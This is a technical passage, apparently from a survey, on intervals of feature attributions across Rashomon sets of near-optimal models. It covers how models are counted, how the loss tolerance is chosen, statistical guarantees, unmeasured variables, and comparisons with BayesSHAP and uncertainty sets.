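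The same formula works for min-max intervals. For a linear model, the square of the s-value equals δ₀/δ, where δ₀ is the tolerance at which the interval reaches zero and δ is the tolerance in use. In the example with two features and a correlation of 0.9, the s-value is 0.92, so the interval again only just includes zero. An s-value still depends only on the two ends of the range, so it does not show how many models lie near either end.

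### The Rashomon Importance Distribution

In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) reintroduce shares of models into the analysis of Rashomon sets. They measure global importance and are concerned that a small change in the data can change the whole set of good models. In one test, they drew 500 bootstrap resamples from a dataset of 124 cases, and the number of good models ranged from ten to over ten thousand across the resamples.

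The range of importance was also unstable. For one variable, it was −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample and 0.33 to 0.36 in another. An importance of zero means that a model does not rely on the variable, so a researcher with the first sample would conclude that some good models do not rely on it, while a researcher with the second would conclude that they all do.

Their method finds the Rashomon set for each resample, calculates the share of its models in which the variable's importance is at most some value *k*, and averages these shares over the resamples:

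$$\mathrm{RID}_j(k)=\mathbb{E}_b\!\left[\frac{\big|\{f\in\mathcal{R}_b:\ \phi_j(f,D_b)\le k\}\big|}{|\mathcal{R}_b|}\right]$$

Here *D*_b is a resampled dataset, 𝓡_b is its Rashomon set, the vertical bars denote the number of models, and φ_j is the importance of variable *j*, not a signed attribution. Calculating this for different values of *k* gives a full distribution instead of two end points. Each resample has equal weight, so a model in a set of ten counts a thousand times as much as a model in a set of ten thousand.

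In simulations with known formulas, Donnelly and colleagues summarised each distribution by a range that ignores outlying values. These ranges contained the true importance about 95 percent of the time and overlapped more from one dataset to another than ranges from methods that use a single Rashomon set.

Their main application looks for genes that help predict how active HIV is in infected human cells. The most important gene, LINC00486, had a 78.4 percent probability of having an importance above zero. The ordinary range of importance over the Rashomon set included zero in 96.2 percent of 738 resamples, so a rule based on the range would almost always have left the gene undecided. The distribution helps researchers decide which genes to test first, which is useful when an experiment costs tens of thousands of dollars per donor. But 78.4 percent would fail a 95 percent rule, so whether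 the gene counts as a finding still depends on a cut-off.

An analyst could adapt the method to signs by replacing importance with a signed attribution and reporting the share of values below zero. This share would reflect disagreement across resamples as well as models, while a min-max interval for one dataset covers only the models.

### How to count models

Calculating a share of models requires a rule for counting them. Counting each decision tree once gives extra weight to predictions that several trees share. Suppose a bank approves only applicants who have both a job and savings. One tree checks for the job first and another for the savings first. Both trees give every applicant the same result and the same attributions, but they count as two models.

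Linear models are infinitely many, so the analyst has to measure volume instead, and Donnelly and colleagues do this in the space of the model's weights. The two-feature example with a correlation of 0.9 shows how much the answer can vary:

| How the analyst draws good models | Share with a negative attribution | Min-max interval |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly from the whole ellipse | 1.2% | [−0.024, 0.624] |
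| Evenly from the edge of the ellipse, after stretching it into a circle | 12.4% | [−0.024, 0.624] |
| Evenly by volume, after adding eight irrelevant features | 0.0003% | [−0.024, 0.624] |

The eight extra features are uncorrelated with the first two and have fitted weights of zero, so they carry no information about the first feature. Adding them still reduces the share of dissenting models several thousandfold, because models with an extreme value of any one weight fill less of the set's volume when there are more dimensions. The interval stays the same because it depends only on which models belong to the set.

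The share of models with a positive attribution also depends on how often a training program produces each model, as an average does. Suppose a Rashomon set contains 20 trees, 19 with attributions from +1 to +3 and one with an attribution of −1. If a program produces each tree equally often, the positive share is 95 percent. If another program produces the dissenting tree in one run out of five, the share is 80 percent. An analyst who requires at least 95 percent would report a positive sign with the first program and no sign with the second, but the range over the full set is [−1, +3] for both.

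Shares do have an advantage when the analyst can examine only a random sample of the models. Hlavac notes that such a sample gives unbiased estimates for Sala-i-Martin's method but can make the extreme bounds too narrow. If one of 1,000 models dissents, a random sample of 100 will omit it 90 percent of the time, and the analyst will then wrongly report sign consensus. The estimated share of dissenters will be either 0 or 1 percent, both close to the true 0.1 percent.

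An analyst who finds only one dissenting model can publish it with the interval, along with its loss and attributions. Readers can then judge whether the model is plausible or whether they would have excluded it from the start.

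## Choosing the tolerance, and the uncertainty an interval does not cover

Min-max intervals widen as the tolerance grows, so a conclusion about a feature's sign holds only at a stated tolerance. Researchers have not agreed on how to choose the tolerance. Many use a fixed percentage of the lowest loss, which is not adjusted for the amount of data, so a highly significant regression coefficient can still have an interval that crosses zero. The interval does not cover sampling error, the effect of unmeasured variables, or noise in calculating the attributions.

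### The tolerance at which an interval reaches zero

An analyst can avoid relying on a single tolerance by reporting δ₀, the tolerance at which the interval first reaches zero, as a percentage of the lowest loss. In the example with two features and a correlation of 0.9, δ₀ is 0.017, which is 1.7 percent if the lowest loss is 1. The feature's contribution then has the same sign in every model within 1 percent of the lowest loss, but not in every model within 5 percent.

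For linear models, δ₀ has an exact formula, and for small trees it can be found from a list of the good trees sorted by loss. *Partial Order in Chaos* suggests sorting any finite collection of models in the same way. If the collection is only a sample of the good models, this gives only an upper bound on δ₀, because a missing model with a lower loss may disagree.

For random forests, the analyst can lower the minimum number of trees until one end of the interval crosses zero, then compute the loss of the forest at that end. This loss is also an upper limit, but it is tighter than the pessimistic error bound for the whole family of forests.

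Another option is to show results over a range of tolerances, as *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* does for the overlap between networks' top features. The paper omits tolerances at which fewer than two networks qualify. The same precaution is needed for intervals, because if only one model in a pool meets the threshold, each interval is a single number and every feature with a non-zero attribution appears to have sign consensus.

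### Fixed percentages

Most studies choose one tolerance, and their choices vary widely. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives a 1 to 3 percent drop in accuracy as a typical tolerance. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* accepted every model within 15 percent of the lowest mean squared error, a midpoint at which the size of the set had stabilised. In a linear model, raising the tolerance from 2 to 15 percent makes every interval 2.7 times as wide.

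A tolerance in percentage points of accuracy also differs from a tolerance set as a percentage of the loss. Suppose the loss is the misclassification rate and an analyst accepts models up to 2 percentage points less accurate than the best. If the best model misclassifies 30 percent of cases, the tolerance is about 7 percent of its loss, but if it misclassifies 5 percent, the tolerance is 40 percent of its loss. When the best model fits the training data almost perfectly, its loss is near zero, so a tolerance set as a percentage of that loss is also near zero. The analyst then needs an absolute tolerance or a loss computed on other data.

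The right tolerance depends partly on what the analyst wants to prove. For the kernel models that imitate COMPAS, Laberge and colleagues set it at 2 percent because the regularised loss has no meaningful units. They did not search for a better value, since they only wanted to show that competing explanations exist. A small tolerance suits that purpose because the attribution for Robert Cannon's race, which changes sign at 2 percent, also does so at every larger tolerance. But the consensus that his age raised his score could fail at 5 or 10 percent.

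### The utility curve and its elbow

*Partial Order in Chaos* also proposes a way to choose the tolerance from the data. With *d* features, explaining one case with a single model yields *d* statements about signs and *d*(*d* − 1)/2 about which of two features matters more. The utility of a tolerance is the share of these statements, over all *N* cases, that remain true in every good model:

$$u(\varepsilon)=\frac{\text{number of statements true in every good model}}{N\,d(d+1)/2}$$

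If good models disagree about whether a case's prediction is above or below the baseline, that case adds nothing to the numerator. For the loan applicant, three features give six possible statements. Three of these hold in all the models (income raised the score, debt lowered it, and income mattered more than debt), so the utility is 0.5.

Utility can only fall as the tolerance rises. The analyst plots utility against tolerance and looks for an "elbow", where the curve flattens and a slightly larger tolerance would remove few further statements. Laberge and colleagues chose their tolerance of 200 for house prices this way. For the census forests, they inspected the trade-off between utility and error and settled on a utility of 0.54, which kept a little over half of the possible statements.

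An elbow describes the average over all features and cases, so the feature contribution that matters to one applicant may still be close to changing sign at the elbow. Only that feature's δ₀ would reveal this. The elbow's position also depends on how the analyst scales the axes, and it does not show that the models to its left are good enough for their purpose.

Using the curve to choose the model class is harder to defend. Laberge and colleagues fitted the house prices with linear, quadratic and cubic splines, and found no significant difference in test error. They kept the quadratic splines because their utility fell most slowly. This choice favours the class whose models agree most, although the other two predicted about as well and might contain good models whose attributions have different signs.

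A rule for choosing the tolerance that was designed for another task may not suit signs. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) uses a set of good models to decide which cases people should label next. It chooses the tolerance that gives the models their highest average accuracy on held-out data, which is 0.016 in its example. Average accuracy does not show whether an accurate but unusual model gives a feature the opposite sign.

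### Why a significant coefficient can have a disputed sign

In linear regression, we can compare the min-max interval directly with a significance test. In large samples, a coefficient is significant at the 5 percent level if its t-statistic is above about 2 in absolute value, meaning that it lies more than two standard errors from zero. Write *L̂* for the lowest mean squared error and *p* for the number of fitted weights. If the errors are independent and have equal variance, the standard error is:

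$$\mathrm{se}_j=\sqrt{\frac{\hat L\,[A^{-1}]_{jj}}{N-p}}$$

The interval contains zero when δ is at least ω̂_j²/[*A*⁻¹]_jj, the loss from dropping the feature. Substituting the standard error turns this condition into:

$$|t_j|\ \le\ \sqrt{(N-p)\,\frac{\delta}{\hat L}}$$

The same condition holds for any attribution in an additive model with a fixed baseline, if *t* is the attribution divided by its own standard error. At a fixed percentage, δ/*L̂* is constant, so the t-statistic needed for sign consensus grows with the square root of the sample size. The next table applies this to the first feature in the example with a correlation of 0.9, assuming that *L̂* is 1 and the tolerance is 2 percent:

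| *N* − *p* | t-statistic needed for sign consensus | Feature's t-statistic | 95% confidence interval | Min-max interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 | 1.3 | [−0.155, 0.755] | [−0.024, 0.624] |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 4.1 | [0.158, 0.442] | [−0.024, 0.624] |
| 100,000 | 44.7 | 41.4 | [0.286, 0.314] | [−0.024, 0.624] |

With 100,000 cases, the coefficient is highly statistically significant, yet its min-max interval still crosses zero. More data narrows the confidence interval but does not change the min-max interval.

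In small samples, by contrast, a coefficient can have sign consensus without being statistically significant. When *N* − *p* is 100, a coefficient with a t-statistic of 1.6 has sign consensus at a 2 percent tolerance but is not significant at the 5 percent level. When *N* − *p* is below about 195, sign consensus at this tolerance does not guarantee significance at that level.

The two methods disagree because they use different standards for what counts as a competing model. Suppose a model's mean squared error is 2 percent above the minimum on 100,000 cases. If the errors are normally distributed, the data are about *e*⁹⁹⁰ times as likely under the best model, so a statistical test would easily distinguish the two. But the 2 percent may make no practical difference to a bank's predictions.

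A tolerance set as a fixed percentage therefore suits the question of whether the bank could have used an acceptably accurate model in which the feature's contribution had the opposite sign. The confidence interval is the right tool for judging the sign of the coefficient in the best linear model, and it would be a mistake to call that sign unknown because the min-max interval contains both positive and negative values.

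### Tolerances that shrink as the data grow

An analyst who wants the interval to reflect sampling error can make the tolerance depend on the sample size. Fisher and colleagues prove a result of this kind, their Proposition 7. It concerns the best model in the class, meaning the one with the lowest average loss over the whole population, which a finite sample cannot identify with certainty. An interval contains this model's attribution with probability at least 1 − α if the tolerance is:

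$$\delta=2B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2N}}$$

Here the tolerance is the amount by which a model's loss may exceed that of a reference model. The analyst must choose the reference model in advance or with separate data. *B* is the largest possible difference between a model's loss and the reference model's on a single case.

The proof uses the fact that the best model does at least as well as the reference model over the population. It may do worse in a particular sample by chance, but Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to be from its expected value, shows that a shortfall larger than δ is unlikely. The best model is therefore probably in the Rashomon set, and if it is, its attribution lies between the lowest and highest in the set. The 2 inside the logarithm is there because several models may tie for best, in which case the ones with the lowest and highest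 attributions must both be in the set.

Proposition 7 covers any property the analyst can compute exactly from the model. A SHAP attribution qualifies if the case and the baseline data are fixed in advance. The more general form starts from a tolerance in the population and adds the same correction, so the interval covers every model within that tolerance.

For the share of wrong classifications, *B* is 1, so at 95 percent confidence the tolerance is 8.6 percentage points with 1,000 cases, 2.7 with 10,000 and 0.86 with 100,000. The census study had about 9,800 test cases, for which the formula gives 2.7 points, close to the 3 points that Laberge and colleagues considered reasonable. However, the guarantee does not apply to their intervals, because they cover only forests with at least 798 trees.

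These tolerances are generous because the result assumes so little about the data. Fisher and colleagues compare it with the profile likelihood interval, a standard confidence interval that also runs from the lowest to the highest value over a set of well-fitting models. It requires a known probability model and a large sample, but its tolerance falls much faster. For linear models, multiplying the number of cases by 100 has these effects:

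| How the analyst sets the tolerance | Change in tolerance | Change in the interval's width |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed percentage of the loss | None | None |
| Proposition 7 | Divided by 10 | Divided by about 3.2 |
| Profile likelihood | Divided by 100 | Divided by 10 |

Laberge and colleagues consider Proposition 7 the most promising basis for choosing a tolerance, but leave extending it to their method for future work. Fisher and colleagues themselves found related guarantees for global importance too wide to be practical, and used the bootstrap instead.

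*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) uses a simpler rule for classifiers. It raises the permitted error rate until the 95 percent confidence interval around that rate no longer overlaps the reference model's interval. If the reference model misclassifies 10 percent of cases, the tolerance is roughly 4 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 0.4 with 100,000. The paper cautions that overlapping intervals are not a formal test of equal error rates and can hide small but significant differences, so some models in the set may be distinguishably worse than the reference.

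A tolerance tied to sample size still does not determine which models belong to the Rashomon set in the population. *Model Selection and Averaging* (2026) addresses this for a list of candidate models fixed beforehand. At a chosen confidence level, it constructs an inner set that contains only true members and an outer set that contains all of them. An analyst could compute attributions over both. Opposite signs within the inner set would show that good models disagree in the population, and a single sign throughout the outer set would show that they agree. The guarantee holds for all tolerances at once, so the analyst can choose one after seeing the data.

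### Sampling error and unmeasured variables

None of these tolerances accounts for variables missing from the data. For example, loan records may omit income even though the best way to predict repayment from the recorded features differs between high and low earners. In *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025) enlarge the Rashomon set to account for missing variables. Their method, UNIVERSE, measures global importance, but much of the reasoning behind it would also apply to signed attributions.

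UNIVERSE treats the true relationship as a collection of sub-models, one for each value of the missing variable. In the loan example, one sub-model is right for high earners and another for low earners. Each makes errors when applied to the other group. The analyst must assume an upper limit, ε_unobs, on the average loss of any sub-model over the whole population. Every sub-model is then in the population's Rashomon set at that threshold.

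The analyst has only a sample, and algorithms such as TreeFARMS add a penalty for complexity that could exclude an accurate sub-model. UNIVERSE therefore raises the threshold by two further amounts:

$$\varepsilon=\varepsilon_{\text{unobs}}+(\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min})\sqrt{\frac{\ln(C/\alpha)}{2N}}+\lambda_{\sup}$$

The middle term covers sampling error. It depends on the range of the loss, from ℓ_min to ℓ_max, and on *C*, an upper limit on the number of models in the population's Rashomon set. With 10,000 cases, a million models, 90 percent confidence and a loss between 0 and 1, it is 0.028. The last term is the largest complexity penalty any model can receive, and more data will not reduce it. If trees have up to eight leaves and a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, this term is 0.08.

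Two more corrections widen the interval itself. One covers the error in estimating a feature's importance in a model from a sample. The other covers possible drift, where a feature's importance in a sub-model is different for the people that sub-model applies to. The analyst must also assume a limit on drift.

Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, covering reoffending, college dropout, credit and wine quality. So that they would know how the outcomes were generated, they split each dataset in half, trained a small tree on each half, and replaced the real outcomes with the trees' predictions. They kept the second tree from using the first tree's features. The missing variable was which half a case came from. They then drew 100 samples of each size, from 100 to 500,000 cases, and analysed them with trees of depth three or less.

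With the larger threshold, the Rashomon sets contained all the sub-models at least 90 percent of the time, which was the target. Sets built without it left out necessary sub-models on every dataset and at every sample size. The full method also met its target of covering the true importance 80 percent of the time. These tests used the true values of ε_unobs and drift, which a real analyst would have to guess. The results therefore support the mathematics but don't show whether any particular guess is right.

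In their credit example, the strongest feature is the External Risk Estimate, a score that banks often buy from outside agencies. When the analyst considers only the recorded features, the score matters in every near-optimal tree. The best tree has a loss of 0.29 (71 percent accuracy). Once ε_unobs reaches 0.32 (68 percent accuracy), the enlarged set contains a model that does not use the score, even with zero drift. Allowing for drift moves this threshold closer to 0.29.

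Donnelly and colleagues conclude that other, more interpretable features could easily replace the score. The calculation supports only the claim that a moderately informative missing variable could make the score unnecessary. It does not identify such a variable or show that one exists. If an interval for global importance reaches zero, a model may perform as well without the feature, but this does not show that the feature's contribution changes sign.

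An analyst could use the same enlarged threshold for signed attributions, because the threshold determines which models belong to the set, regardless of what the analyst measures in them. If the case and baseline are fixed, the resulting interval would cover the feature's attribution in every sub-model, and a sign consensus would hold for any value of the missing variable, up to the assumed ε_unobs.

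### Intervals for other kinds of uncertainty

Other methods also put an interval around an attribution but vary something else. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, introduce BayesSHAP, which measures the noise in estimating one model's attributions. Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues (2024), in *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning*, also explain a single model but vary the population from which its inputs come. Marx, Park and colleagues (2023), in *But Are You Sure?*, construct uncertainty sets for the explanation of the best model in a class. The intervals can look identical on a chart, but crossing zero has a different meaning in each:

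| Interval | Held fixed | What varies | Meaning of a zero crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max interval | Data, case and baseline | Model | Good models give the feature opposite signs |
| BayesSHAP | Model, case and baseline | Random inputs used in the estimate | The estimate is too noisy to settle the sign in this model |
| SHAP interval | Model and case | Distribution of the inputs | The sign in this model depends on the assumed population |
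| Uncertainty set | Model class, case and confidence level | Sample of data | The data do not settle the sign in the best model |

Software usually estimates SHAP by running the model on a random selection of altered inputs. BayesSHAP expresses the resulting uncertainty as a credible interval, a range that contains the attribution with a stated probability. The interval shrinks toward a point as the number of altered inputs grows, so an analyst can resolve an unclear sign with more computation unless the attribution is exactly zero. Halving the width takes about four times as many inputs. Slack and colleagues derive a formula for how many more inputs are needed to reach a chosen width.

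This noise can be considerable. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, repeatedly explained the same predictions of the same models, drawing a new baseline sample of 100 cases each time. For one refused loan applicant, two runs shared none of their top three features. With a neural network trained on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top feature differed in 43 percent of comparisons between runs. Rerunning SHAP generally changed explanations more than retraining the model did on the study's two larger datasets, though retraining usually mattered more on the two smaller ones.

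Hwang and colleagues measured rankings and sizes, not signs, but their result suggests a risk for min-max intervals. Suppose 100 good models all give a feature an attribution of exactly 0.1, and each estimate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest estimate will typically be about −0.025, so the interval seems to cross zero even though the models agree. Using the same baseline sample for every model removes much of this false disagreement.

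A more repeatable calculation is not necessarily more accurate. Summarising the baseline data by a few cluster centres made reruns agree much better, but it in effect replaced the baseline with a different one. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three features often differed substantially from those computed with the full training data.

Cifuentes and colleagues study the choice of population itself. They consider classifiers with yes-or-no features, treat the features as independent, and allow the share of people with each feature to lie anywhere within a range. In one example, a classifier accepts a case if at most one of its three features, *x*, *y* and *z*, is present. For a case with none of them, the attribution of *z* is:

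$$\phi_z=\tfrac{1}{6}\,p_z\,(3p_x+3p_y-4p_xp_y)$$

*p*_x is the share of the population with feature *x*, and likewise for *y* and *z*. If *p*_x is between 1/3 and 1/2, *p*_y is 1 and *p*_z is between 1/3 and 2/3, the attribution ranges from 0.14 to 0.30. The absence of *z* therefore favours acceptance in all these populations.

The extremes always occur where every share is at one end of its range, so eight features require checking 256 combinations, and each additional feature doubles that number. Cifuentes and colleagues prove that deciding whether an attribution can change sign is NP-complete even for a decision tree, so no known algorithm solves the problem efficiently in general. Computing a tree's attribution for one known population is easy.

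In their test on California house prices, they estimated the shares from samples of different sizes and explained 20 predictions of one tree. Even with samples of 12.8 percent of the data, the full ranking of features could change for ten of the 20 predictions.

Uncertainty sets are the closest of the three to a min-max interval, and one version is exactly a min-max interval with a particular tolerance. Marx and colleagues assume a model class simple enough that, with probability at least 1 − α, every model's sample loss is within η of its population loss. When this holds, the model with the lowest population loss has a sample loss at most η above its population loss. Its population loss is no higher than that of the model that fits the sample best, and that model's population loss is at most η above the lowest sample loss. The model with the lowest population loss is therefore in the Rashomon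 set with a tolerance of 2η. Unlike Proposition 7, this argument does not need a reference model chosen in advance.

These sets shrink with more data because η falls as the sample grows. Marx and colleagues distinguish auditing a trained model from using explanations to learn about the world, and they designed the sets for the second purpose. An interval that excludes zero establishes, with the stated confidence, the sign of the feature's contribution in the best model in the class. This conclusion extends to the true relationship only if the class contains it.

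There are also two narrower kinds of uncertainty set for analysts who can specify in advance how plausible different models are. In a simulation with two highly correlated features, only one of which affected the outcome, refitting a linear model to 100 subsamples consistently underestimated the importance of the feature that did. All three kinds of uncertainty set contained the true value.

For complex models, an analyst can usually only approximate the ends of the interval based on 2η. Marx and colleagues train models to balance a low loss against an extreme attribution, then keep the models with the most extreme attributions among those that meet the loss threshold. The resulting interval lies within the exact one and may be narrower, so it may lose its guarantee.
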